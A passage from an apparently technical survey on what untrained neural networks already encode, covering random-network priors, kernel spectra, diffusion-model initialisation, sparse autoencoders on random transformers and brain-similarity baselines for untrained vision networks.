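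The standard DiT, however, has different features at initialisation, because Peebles and Xie also zero the factors that scale each block's contribution. Every block therefore initially passes its input through unchanged. With an all-zero image as the probe, the tokens then differ only in their position embeddings, which are fixed sines and cosines. Attention therefore affects the matrix $A$ of a fully random DiT but not that of a standard DiT. The experiments support a link between the matrix of a fully or partly randomised network and later performance, and it would be worth checking which version predicts performance best.

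### Why classifiers seem to prefer the opposite

Classifiers learn best along directions with large eigenvalues. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) relates this to the neural tangent kernel. Convolutional classifiers did better when the target pattern was more closely aligned with the kernel, as it was for the first anisotropy directions. In rotation experiments, classifiers got worse when Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reversed the order of each image's coefficients in the basis of anisotropy directions, whereas a reversed pairing improved diffusion models.

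Floros and colleagues note that the two settings are not directly comparable, but suggest that the contrast may hint at a fundamental trade-off between discriminative and generative modelling. They leave the question to future work. The linear models allow a few inferences about it.

The two predictions concern different matrices, which matters for the gradient noise. If the fixed matrix acts on the denoiser's input instead of its output, so that $f(x) = \Theta\Phi x$, the average error shrinks at the same rates as before. But the total error left by gradient noise is proportional to the sum of all the eigenvalues, whichever eigenvector the data follow. Strong directions therefore have a lasting penalty only when the fixed matrix acts on the output. Floros and colleagues did not measure the input-gradient matrix of their U-Net or DiT, so their experiments can't show how much the input and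 output sides each contribute.

Classification and denoising also differ in how many directions the network must learn. In both linear models, the network learns a direction at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue times the input variance along it. A classifier has to learn one direction and ignore the rest. Unequal rates help if the signal lies along a strong direction, because the network learns the signal before it fits the noise. A denoiser's output must be correct in every direction, so the slowest direction limits its training. For the one-pattern datasets at $\sigma = 1$, only about one part in 65,000 of the ideal network's average squared output lies along the pattern.

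The two results can also be read as a single rule, that an architecture does well if the untrained function already has large gradients where the trained function needs them and small gradients elsewhere. A classifier's output must change a lot along the direction that separates the classes, while a diffusion model's implied log-density must change little along the data. This reading depends on treating the output of a random diffusion network as a gradient, so it has the same weakness as the probability bound.

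An experiment could distinguish these explanations by measuring a diffusion model's error along the data and across it separately at several points in training. The linear model predicts that strong directions will have lower error than weak ones early in training and higher error at the end.

### Harmonic bases

Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, offer another account of what convolutional diffusion models are biased towards. They study the Jacobian of a trained denoiser, the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its input. If the network has no additive constants, its output equals the Jacobian times the noisy image. Denoising then splits the image into components along the Jacobian's eigenvectors and shrinks each component by its eigenvalue. The eigenvectors are oscillating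 patterns that adapt to the shapes in the image, which they call geometry-adaptive harmonic bases. They acknowledge that these bases still lack a precise mathematical definition.

The waves that Floros and colleagues found in the untrained U-Net look similar, and they also adapt to a picture if the probes are noisy copies of it. But their method averages the outputs of many untrained networks, while the other describes how a trained network treats a particular image. Their method also ranks the waves, whereas a preference for harmonic patterns does not determine which of them the network will model best.

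Transformers seem to lack the harmonic patterns. An, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers*, trained a DiT directly on pixels and did not find them in its Jacobian. Floros and colleagues did not find them in the untrained DiT either, but the matrix they analysed has repeated eigenvalues, which make its eigenvectors partly arbitrary. The eigenvalues of a trained network's Jacobian need not repeat, so An and colleagues' result is stronger evidence. Their paper instead connects generalisation in DiTs with the locality of attention, meaning that each output token depends mainly on nearby input tokens.

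Locality may come from the images rather than the network, which is the thesis of *Locality in image diffusion models emerges from data statistics* (2025), by Lukoianov, Yuan, Solomon and Sitzmann. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) also starts from the observation that real data often have spatial locality, and reports that models which denoise images locally have worked well in practice.

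Data alone can produce both locality and waves, as a small Gaussian example shows. Let the data covariance $C$ be the four-position matrix from the section on convolutional layers, in which neighbouring pixels have correlation 0.5 and opposite pixels have correlation 0. At $\sigma = 1$ the best denoiser is the matrix $C(C+I)^{-1}$, which estimates each pixel as $5/12$ of its own noisy value plus $1/6$ of each neighbour minus $1/12$ of the opposite pixel. Its eigenvectors are the same Fourier waves as those of $C$. Any architecture that learned the task perfectly would have this matrix as its Jacobian, with or without convolutions.

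The Jacobian of a trained network alone therefore can't show that a pattern comes from the architecture. The matrix of Floros and colleagues avoids this problem when the probe is an all-zero image, since no image data enter it. The waves in the untrained U-Net must come from the architecture, even if training on the data would push the network towards similar ones. For the DiT, a comparison on images without local structure would help show whether local attention comes from the architecture or the data.

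## Random networks as a prior over functions, and what it explains about generalisation

The linear models of classifiers and denoisers start from a random function and follow how training changes it. One can also skip training, keep only the random functions that fit the data, and ask how well they perform on new data. Each random draw of a network's weights gives a function, so the architecture and the weight distribution together define a probability for every function. Bayesian statisticians call this distribution a prior, and here it makes some functions far more likely than others.

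### A prior small enough to write down

A single threshold neuron with two weights and no bias outputs 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Both weights follow the same bell curve centred on zero. There are eight ways to label the three inputs $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and the neuron produces them with very unequal probabilities.

| Labels of (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | Weights that produce them | Probability |
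|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | both positive | 1/4 |
| 0, 0, 0 | both negative | 1/4 |
| 1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1 | opposite signs, positive one larger | 1/8 each |
| 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 0 | opposite signs, negative one larger | 1/8 each |
| 0, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 0 | none | 0 |

The crudest way to learn from this prior is to draw networks until one fits every training example. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) calls this guess and check. Suppose the only training example is $(1,1)$ with label 1. Half of all draws fit it, and three quarters of those also give $(1,0)$ the label 1. If all eight labellings were equally likely, the example would carry no information about $(1,0)$, so the learner's preference for label 1 there comes entirely from the prior.

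The differences in probability between functions grow quickly with the number of inputs. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, about $3 \times 10^{38}$. A neuron with seven weights outputs 0 for every combination whenever all its weights are negative, which happens on average once in 128 random draws of the weights.

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argue that deep networks are biased towards simple functions. A short procedure turns weights into a function by inserting them into the architecture and evaluating it on every input. This procedure is nonlinear, and in a large network many settings of the weights give the same function. Under these conditions, the probability that random weights produce a function should fall roughly exponentially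 with the length of the function's shortest description. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found an approximately exponential decline in random networks. Pushing the networks towards the chaotic phase weakened the bias and made them generalise worse.

### How complex random networks are

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, asked which parts of an architecture produce the bias. They sampled random networks with two inputs, evaluated each on a regular grid and treated the result as a greyscale image. Their main measure of complexity is the average frequency in the image, weighted by each frequency's strength. For example, a function made of a one-cycle wave of strength 3 and a five-cycle wave of strength 1 has complexity $(3 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 5)/4 = 2$. They also measured the order of the polynomials needed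 to describe the function and how well a standard algorithm could compress its values. The measures agreed closely.

Almost every random ReLU network had low complexity, at any depth and any weight scale. Networks with GELU and similar smooth activations were nearly as simple, though their complexity rose slightly with depth and weight scale. It rose much more with tanh, sine or Gaussian activations. This fits the phases described for depth, since large weights make a tanh network chaotic and ReLU has no chaotic phase. Width made no difference. Skip connections kept complexity low for every activation, layer normalisation removed the effect of the weight scale, and gates that multiply two signals together raised complexity.

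A preference for simple functions is therefore a property of particular designs. Teney and colleagues built a counterexample, a network of sine waves in which every frequency is equally strong. With random weights, it produces functions that look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but they found it practically useless.

The bias carries over to trained networks, where it can help or hurt generalisation. In one task, the input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder when their sum was divided by 10, 7 or 4. Smaller divisors make the label alternate faster as the sum increases. ReLU networks generalised only for the divisor 10. For 7 and 4, they could reach perfect training accuracy and still fail on new inputs. Some networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian activations learned all three versions after Teney and colleagues tuned a constant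 that multiplies the input of each activation. The best constant was larger for harder versions. Other activations failed whatever the constant, so matching the complexity of the target helps but is not enough.

According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a follow-up argues that ReLU networks are near-optimal for classifying images but inadequate for other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

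Untrained language models showed a similar pattern. Teney and colleagues had GPT-2 models with random weights generate 100 tokens each and measured how well the sequences compressed. The default GELU models produced fairly simple sequences, ReLU made them simpler, and tanh and sine made them more complex. Untrained GPT-2 models are biased towards particular tokens, which may explain part of this, because text that keeps repeating one token compresses well.

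### Kernel eigenvalues rank the functions

For very wide networks, the kernel determines the whole prior. Each of its eigenvectors assigns a value to every input, so it is a function. The corresponding eigenvalue is the average squared coefficient of that function in a random network's output.

A network with one wide hidden ReLU layer and no biases has a spectrum that one can work out by hand if the inputs lie on a circle. The similarity of two inputs then depends only on the angle $\delta$ between them, and the arc-cosine formula becomes a sum of waves:

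$$C = 0.405 + 0.5\cos\delta + 0.090\cos 2\delta + 0.0036\cos 4\delta + 0.0007\cos 6\delta + \dots$$

The eigenfunctions are waves around the circle. The constant function has eigenvalue 0.405. For each of the remaining waves, the eigenvalue is half the wave's coefficient in the kernel's cosine series, because the average of a squared cosine is one half.

If gradient descent trains only the last layer, with very small steps on half the mean squared error, the error along each eigenfunction shrinks like $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. The network therefore learns the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues first. Researchers call this order, from slow waves to fast ones, spectral bias.

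The same eigenvalues determine how much data the network needs. If the training inputs are $n$ evenly spaced points and the labels contain noise of variance 1, Gaussian process regression recovers about $n\lambda/(n\lambda + 1)$ of each wave, which reaches half at $n = 1/\lambda$.

| Function on the circle | Eigenvalue | Time to halve the error | Examples to recover half |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 0.405 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
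| 1 cycle | 0.25 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 2 cycles | 0.045 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 cycles | 0 | never | never |
| 4 cycles | 0.0018 | 385 | 555 |
| 6 cycles | 0.00033 | 2,100 | 3,000 |

Learning a six-cycle wave takes about 750 times as many examples as learning a one-cycle wave. The value for three cycles is zero because ReLU is the sum of a straight line, $u/2$, and a symmetric function, $|u|/2$. The line contributes the one-cycle wave, and the symmetric part repeats every half turn, so it contains only even numbers of cycles. Adding biases or a second hidden layer would make the three-cycle value nonzero.

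### What locality and pooling save

When inputs have many coordinates, the prior's weight on a function depends as much on how many functions share a kernel term as on the size of that term. For example, an input might be a row of 1,024 pixels, each $+1$ or $-1$, with a label equal to the product of two of them. The fully connected ReLU kernel contains a term $0.159\,\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the similarity between two inputs. Squaring $\rho$ spreads this term over all 523,776 products of two pixels, so each product has an eigenvalue of about $3 \times 10^{-7}$.

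A kernel method's prediction is a weighted sum of $n$ functions, one for each training example. Across $N$ unrelated functions of equal size, such sums can capture at most a fraction $n/N$ of each function on average. A kernel method therefore needs hundreds of thousands of examples when the two pixels that matter aren't known in advance.

Convolution reduces the number of pixel products in the kernel. In a network with one convolutional layer, filters of width 9, circular padding and a flattened readout, the kernel is an average over windows, so it contains only products of pixels that share a window. Global average pooling sums each product over all positions, leaving one function for each distance between the two pixels.

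| Kernel | Products of two pixels it contains |
|---|---|
| Fully connected | 523,776 |
| Convolutional, flattened readout | 8,192 |
| Convolutional, average pooling | 8 |

Locality cuts the number of functions by a factor of 64, and pooling cuts it by a further factor of 1,024, the number of positions. The number of samples the kernel method needs falls in the same way. A locally connected network also gets the first reduction, since it has the same kernel as a convolutional network without pooling.

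The benefit depends on the task. If the label is the product of two distant pixels, neither convolutional kernel can learn it with a single layer. If it is the product of two neighbouring pixels at a fixed position, the pooled kernel can't learn it, because pooling discards position. The pooled kernel did best among the Gaussian processes that Novak and colleagues tested on photographs, where nearby pixels matter and objects can appear anywhere.

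### Guess and check against gradient descent

If the prior already favours functions that generalise, gradient descent may do little more than find a network that fits. Chiang and colleagues proposed a version of this idea, the volume hypothesis, under which good solutions occupy far more of the space of weights than bad ones. They tested it by guess and check on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 2 to 32 training images. Larger sets were impractical because a function that labels two classes by coin toss fits 32 images only once in about four billion tries.

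Chiang and colleagues used a LeNet with over 10,000 weights, which could in principle fit the training images and misclassify all 10,000 test images. Guess and check still produced networks about as accurate as those from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on small random batches of data. They say in the slides of their talk, *Loss landscape is all you need*, that they compared only networks with similar training loss after rescaling the weights, and that SGD would otherwise have done much better.

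Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the near-tie between SGD and guess and check to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between $-1$ and $1$, which gives large outputs. Once such a network classifies the training images correctly, its loss is tiny and its gradients vanish, so SGD stops early. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6% from these weights, and guess and check reached 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check's accuracy did not change, because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network doesn't affect its classifications.

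Peleg and Hein also ran SGD starting from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted every training image, yet further training improved the test accuracy of almost all of them. SGD must therefore be biased towards a small minority of the networks that fit the training data.

Wider networks generalised better under SGD and about the same under guess and check, which suggests that the optimiser causes the improvement. Deeper networks generalised worse under guess and check and no better under SGD, which Peleg and Hein attribute to the architecture. These experiments used at most 32 training images, and the effect of depth depends on the setting. In matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network, guess and check provably generalises worse as width increases and better as depth increases.

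Larger datasets require estimating how much of the weight space each kind of solution occupies. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, did this on four tasks using algorithms from molecular simulation. At low training loss, the most common kind of network generally did better on new data than the networks SGD found. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, which makes it less relevant to the wide networks used in practice.

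Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They studied small convolutional networks whose weights are all $+1$ or $-1$, using 30, 300 and 600 training images in ten classes. Their sampler moves between weight settings by flipping a few weights at a time, and steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. They used the number of visits to estimate how many networks have each combination. The longest run took almost four weeks, with 968 million steps per walker.

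The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the basic network, which has about 76,000 weights. The first number in each pair is the most common accuracy among networks that fit all the training images, and the second is the average accuracy after gradient descent on the full training set.

| Training images | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5, 58.7 | 31.7, 58.8 |
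| 300 | 66.6, 83.2 | 62.1, 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0, 88.5 | 67.3, 76.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the data increase. The gap between random sampling and gradient descent does generally shrink in percentage points, but the ratio of their errors does not always fall. On the digits, a typical random network made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, and the ratio also rose for the deeper and wider networks. On the clothing images, the ratio fell for all three networks. Gradient descent beat random sampling in all 18 combinations of network, dataset and training set size.

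The architecture matters whether one uses the optimiser or guess and check, because both need a prior in which simple functions are common. Teney and colleagues reproduced the success of guess and check with a different loss function, but not when they replaced the ordinary network with their network of equally strong sine waves.

Guess and check is infeasible for a network of any practical size. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the probability of drawing a network that behaves almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small language model, from its initial distribution. They got about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, though their method tends to underestimate the probability. Such estimates are still useful for comparing networks, and overfitted networks had lower estimated probabilities than networks that generalise.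 Scherlis and Belrose think training probably does not sample fitting networks exactly in proportion to their prior probability. They favour a weaker hypothesis, in which this proportion holds between separate low-loss regions but not within each one.

### Why a random fit can generalise

A short argument, which Pakman and colleagues credit to Berchenko and to Buzaglo and colleagues, explains why guess and check works when the target is common in the prior. Let $p$ be the probability of drawing the target function. The target always fits the data, so the search ends after about $1/p$ draws on average, if not earlier. A function that is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs fits $n$ random examples with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. The expected number of such bad functions that pass the check during the search is therefore at most about $e^{-\varepsilon n}/p$, which is small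 once $n$ is well above

$$\frac{\ln(1/p)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The formula depends on the probability of the target, and the number of weights does not appear in it. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) showed that this probability can be surprisingly large if a narrow network computes the target. Suppose every weight is $-1$, $0$ or $1$ with equal probability, and a network of width 10 computes the target. A network of width 1,000 also computes it if ten neurons in each layer copy the narrow network and ignore the rest. This fixes the 1,000 incoming weights of each of the ten neurons, most of them to zero. The other 990 neurons can have any weights, because they do not affect the network's output.

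With ten layers, the copy fixes 100,000 weights out of ten million, so $\ln(1/p)$ is at most about 110,000. Reaching 10% error then takes on the order of a million examples, compared with 110 million if every weight had to be right. These upper limits are rather loose, but they show why extra width requires so few additional examples.

The count fails for ordinary weights, which vary continuously and are never exactly zero. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, repaired it by proving that a wide ReLU network still computes nearly the same function if all its weights move slightly. They consider a network drawn uniformly from all those of width $W$ and depth $D$ that fit the data, with weights of bounded size. If a network of width $w$ and depth $d$ explains the data, the error is at most of the order of

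$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n},$$

apart from logarithms and a factor that grows in proportion to the numbers of inputs and outputs. The bound holds for every small network that explains the data, so the smallest one determines the rate.

Madhow and Wang also allow some labels to be wrong, and the random network must fit these along with the correct ones. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the error in deep networks is at most of order $W\varepsilon$, where $W$ is the width. This bound is weak for wide networks, because at width 100 it is useless if 1% of the labels are wrong.

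*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* objects to explanations of this kind. Classical learning theory defines simplicity for whole classes of models and proves that it leads to generalisation, whereas the newer accounts define simplicity for individual models and, according to the paper, have no such proof. The theorems on random networks do provide one, but they assume that a small network explains the data, and whether this holds for photographs or text is an empirical question. The prior can also favour the wrong functions, as it did for the modular sums on which ReLU networks failed.

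### What fixed features miss

In the kernel account, the kernel stays fixed while the network learns, so the ranking of functions stays fixed too. This can be a large disadvantage, for example when the function to be learned is the product of two pixels.

The fully connected kernel needs hundreds of thousands of examples because it must treat all 523,776 products alike, even when the data clearly favour one. A learner that tried each product in turn would need about 30 examples. Each wrong product agrees with a random example half the time, so after 30 examples the expected number of wrong products that fit them all is about 0.0005.

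A small ReLU network can compute the product with two neurons and a constant, since $x_1x_2 = |x_1 + x_2| - 1$ for pixels that are $+1$ or $-1$. The bound of Madhow and Wang therefore applies. For a network of given size, it grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the kernel's requirement grows with the square of that number. Both describe random networks that fit the data, but at finite width, choosing a network that fits also selects its hidden features, which can then concentrate on the two pixels that matter. In the infinite-width limit, the same selection leaves the features unchanged.

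Real networks change their features during training, which probably partly explains why they outperform pooled Gaussian processes on photographs. The theorem concerns a learning rule that chooses uniformly at random among all the networks that fit the training data. Madhow and Wang describe this rule as the "dumbest possible", and nobody can run it at a useful size. The theorem does not establish that gradient descent finds the small network.

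## Reading trained models against an untrained baseline

A network's architecture alone can produce patterns that researchers often credit to training. For example, *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* describes an earlier finding that face-selective units appear in a network with random weights. Face-selective units in a trained network are therefore weak evidence that the network learned about faces. The difference between a trained network and a random one of the same architecture is better evidence, provided the comparison is fair. Researchers have repeatedly compared trained and random networks when interpreting language models and when studying how networks resemble the brain, with uneven results.

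### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a feature vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$x \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\, d_j .$$

The number of directions $m$ is many times the length of $x$, and nearly all the coefficients $z_j$, called latents, are zero for any one input. Training determines the directions $d_j$ and the rule that computes the latents. Researchers hope each latent will correspond to one concept.

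An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of latents, so a language model usually interprets them. The model is given passages on which a latent is active, writes a description, and then uses the description to tell active examples from inactive ones. Its success rate is the latent's interpretability score.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on four altered versions of each.

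| Version | Random part | What it keeps from training |
|---|---|---|
| Initial checkpoint | all weights | nothing |
| Matched noise | all weights | the mean and variance of each weight matrix |
| Matched noise with trained embeddings | all weights between the input and output tables | the two tables, plus those means and variances |
| Control | the input vectors, drawn anew for every token | all other weights |

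In the largest model, the interpretability scores of the random versions overlapped with those of the trained one. The control scored close to chance, although it was the only altered version that kept all its trained layers. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew.

The control shows that the scores depend on each word piece always entering the network as the same vector, as it does in every other version. Skip connections carry much of that vector through the random blocks, so an autoencoder can assign a latent to the word piece, and a description such as "the word *of*" will then predict the latent's activations well. Heap and colleagues suggest more generally that text already has a sparse structure, which random networks preserve or even amplify, but they do not settle on a mechanism.

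Heap and colleagues did find one simple statistic that separated the trained models from the random ones: the entropy of each latent's activation distribution over tokens. A latent that responds to a single token has entropy 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has entropy $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, so later latents depended less on particular tokens. In the random models, entropy was generally lower and the latents did not grow more complex with depth. High entropy alone does not indicate learning, since the control had the highest values.

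Reconstruction quality is the usual alternative to an interpretability score. However, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an autoencoder with unlimited latents could reconstruct every input perfectly with one active latent per input and still explain nothing. Their benchmark therefore adds tests of what researchers can do with the latents. In one test, they edit latents to make the model place Paris in Japan while still naming French as the city's language. Across more than 200 autoencoders, better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on these tests. Editing tests also require a model that has learned the facts being edited, so a randomly initialised model cannot pass them by accident.

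### Random directions in the autoencoder

The opposite experiment keeps the language model trained and makes part of the autoencoder random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this mainly with Gemma-2-2B, whose feature vectors have 2,304 entries, and autoencoders with 73,728 latents. One baseline froze the directions $d_j$ at random values. Another froze the weights that decide when each latent is active. A third let the directions move, but only while their cosine similarity to the random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. (Two unrelated random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.)

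| Measure | Random baselines | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Recognising concepts from single latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A random language model would fail the editing test, but passing it does not validate the autoencoder's directions. A trained language model's features are rich enough that a long list of nearly random directions contains useful ones.

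Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from known directions. Each vector had 100 entries and was a sum of about 20 directions out of a fixed set of 3,200, some far more common than others. Four standard autoencoder designs all reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct data well while missing most of the true directions, at least when they outnumber the dimensions by 32 to 1.

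### Untrained networks and the first visual area

Neuroscientists faced the same problem earlier. Convolutional networks trained on photographs predict activity in the visual cortex, possibly because training teaches them what the brain has also learned. Truzzi and Cusack (2020) tested this explanation in *Can visual object representations in the human brain be modelled* by including networks with random weights, and later reports also found that such networks rival trained ones.

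The common method, representational similarity analysis, compares two kernels. For every pair of images, researchers measure how different the two brain responses are, usually as one minus their correlation across voxels (the small cubes of tissue that a scanner measures). They do the same with the network's feature vectors, then compute the rank correlation between the two lists of differences.

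Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, applied this method to brain scans of three people who saw 720 pictures of objects. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, an untrained network scored 0.053 and the same network after ordinary training scored 0.022. Both correlations are tiny, but the agreement between one person's brain and the other two, a rough guide to what a good model could reach, was only 0.051. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, 2026) reports that describing each image only by its average brightness gave 0.054, and that the untrained network's lead disappeared when both networks saw images at the 32-pixel size used in training.

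Leutenegger has since noted on both papers that these results depend on the analysis. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) traced the lead to how the analysis normalised the brain data.

Suppose that the response to image $i$ is $g_i\,p + r_i$. The profile $p$ is the same for all images, $g_i$ is the strength of the response, and $r_i$ is specific to the image. Let $p$ and every $r_i$ have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another, and let half the images have strength 3 and half strength 1. The similarity of two patterns is then

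$$\frac{g_i g_j}{\sqrt{g_i^2+1}\,\sqrt{g_j^2+1}},$$

which is 0.9 for two strong responses, 0.67 for a strong and a weak one, and 0.5 for two weak ones. Two images that both excite V1 look alike whatever they show. Subtracting the average pattern changes the order. Pairs of equal strength, strong or weak, now have similarity 0.5, and mixed pairs have $-0.5$.

Random ReLU networks have a common profile too, because their features have a positive mean. In Leutenegger's networks, the part common to all images accounted for 71% of the average squared length of the untrained feature vectors and 64% of the trained ones. The differences between images therefore depended more on overall response strength in the untrained network. The differences in the brain data also depended more on response strength when the common profile was left in, so the untrained network matched them better. Neither network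 predicted the strength of individual responses better than the other.

The table gives the untrained network's score minus the trained network's. THINGS is the dataset of 720 objects. The Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD) has brain scans of eight people looking at photographs.

| Comparison at V1 | THINGS | NSD |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity analysis, raw brain responses | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| Similarity analysis, brain responses normalised within each scanning session | +0.005 | −0.012 |
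| Similarity analysis, raw brain responses, standardised network features | +0.002 | −0.004 |
| Fitted prediction of each voxel | −0.043 | −0.054 |

The last row uses ridge regression, which predicts each voxel's response from the network's features and penalises large coefficients. It also fits a constant for each voxel, which absorbs the common profile, so the normalisation has no effect. The trained network did better than the untrained one for all eight people in NSD.

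The evidence for this reversal is good. Before downloading the raw NSD responses, Leutenegger predicted in writing that they would create an untrained advantage, and this held for all eight people. Subtracting the effect of response strength from both sides brought the advantage from $+0.116$ to $-0.009$. However, in THINGS the untrained network still leads by 0.023 when the analysis uses Euclidean distance, and nobody has found out why. In addition, 24 of Leutenegger's 88 advance predictions failed.

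### Object areas and wide random networks

Training helps more clearly in the lateral occipital complex (LOC), an area that responds to objects. In the THINGS data the trained network scored 0.008 there and the untrained one $-0.003$. The difference is small, but it had the same sign in all 36 combinations of normalisation and distance that Leutenegger tried, and the confidence interval excluded zero in 20 of them. With the fitted readout, the trained network also scored higher in an object area for all eight people in NSD. This fits the general pattern described in a chapter title of Farahat's (2025) thesis, that random-weight networks of sufficient complexity predict responses in "early, but not late, visual cortex".

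In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues made a similar comparison further along the visual pathway, in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), using untrained and trained versions of nine architectures. After training and fitting, all nine predicted IT well.

Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner (2025) make the most ambitious case for architecture. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they made the last layer of random networks extremely wide and fitted a linear map from its features to brain responses. Widening improved the predictions a little for fully connected networks and vision transformers, and far more for convolutional networks. The best convolutional networks predicted responses in the early visual cortex of humans nearly as well as a trained AlexNet (an early convolutional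 network for photographs), and reached about 70% of its performance in higher areas. Some rivalled AlexNet on recordings from monkey inferotemporal cortex (IT).

Two controls show that the result depends on the architecture. Removing the ReLU sharply lowered performance, and extra width stopped helping. Shuffling the pixels, so that each filter covered scattered points instead of a patch, also lowered performance, although the number of weights stayed about the same. Both results fit the theory of random features. A linear network gains nothing from width once it has as many features as inputs, and a convolutional kernel treats nearby pixels in the picture specially only if they are also close together in the array.

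The linear map also makes this study less vulnerable to the normalisation problem. Its main claim, that random networks approach a trained one, still holds after Leutenegger's correction, because they can come close to the trained network without matching it. The random networks resembled the brain but were not good at recognition, and a simple classifier on top of the best one did far worse than AlexNet at labelling scenes.

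*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* reports random-weight networks that match the brain better than trained classifiers do. However, an evolutionary search selected their architectures for this match, so these networks are a poor example of what an architecture provides without optimisation.

### Random layers between trained embeddings

A network can also learn a task while most of its weights stay random. Zhong and Andreas (2024), cited by Heap and colleagues, trained only the embeddings of transformers and left the other weights at their random values. The transformers acquired surprising algorithmic abilities.

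A simplified model shows how a transformer with random internal layers can find the remainder of $a + b$ on division by 10, for numbers from 0 to 99, when its embeddings and output table are trained. Uniform attention, which random transformers come close to, averages the vectors of the two tokens. If the embeddings are random, the next layer receives thousands of unrelated points, one for each pair of numbers. If training places the number $a$ at position $a$ along a line, the average depends only on $a + b$, so the next layer receives just 199 different points. Neurons in a random ReLU layer with biases switch on at different places along the line, and the trained output table can combine them into a function that repeats every ten steps.

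Only the embeddings in this model are trained, and the random layers supply a general-purpose set of nonlinear functions. The third version in Heap and colleagues' table, which has random layers between trained embeddings, is therefore a partly trained network. If it shows the same pattern as the fully trained model, the pattern may still come from training, but possibly only from training the embeddings.

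### What remains of the seed

Li and colleagues found that an untrained language model's preference for particular tokens persists through training. Their method, SeedPrint, uses this preference to distinguish models trained identically from different seeds, and it still works when the data change considerably. Training may still replace most of a network's initial structure, since a faint trace is enough to identify a model.

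Many trained language models direct a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, even if that token means little. Li and colleagues attribute this pattern, called an attention sink, to a difference between positions that exists before training. In a model that reads from left to right, averaging produces such a difference because early tokens have few others to average over. With uniform attention and perpendicular vectors of length 1, the average has squared length 1 for the first token and 0.01 for the hundredth.

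Checking the attention weights alone would miss the architecture's part in the attention sink. In a standard untrained model the weights are almost uniform, so there is no sink, and a researcher could conclude that training alone produced it. An untrained baseline can show that a pattern did not need training, but the absence of a pattern at initialisation doesn't show that the architecture had no part in it.

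### How trained weights differ from random ones

The derivations for random layers treat the weights as independent of one another and of the layer's input, and the first training step breaks both assumptions. For a layer with weight matrix $W$, gradient descent makes the change

$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_\mu e_\mu h_\mu^\top ,$$

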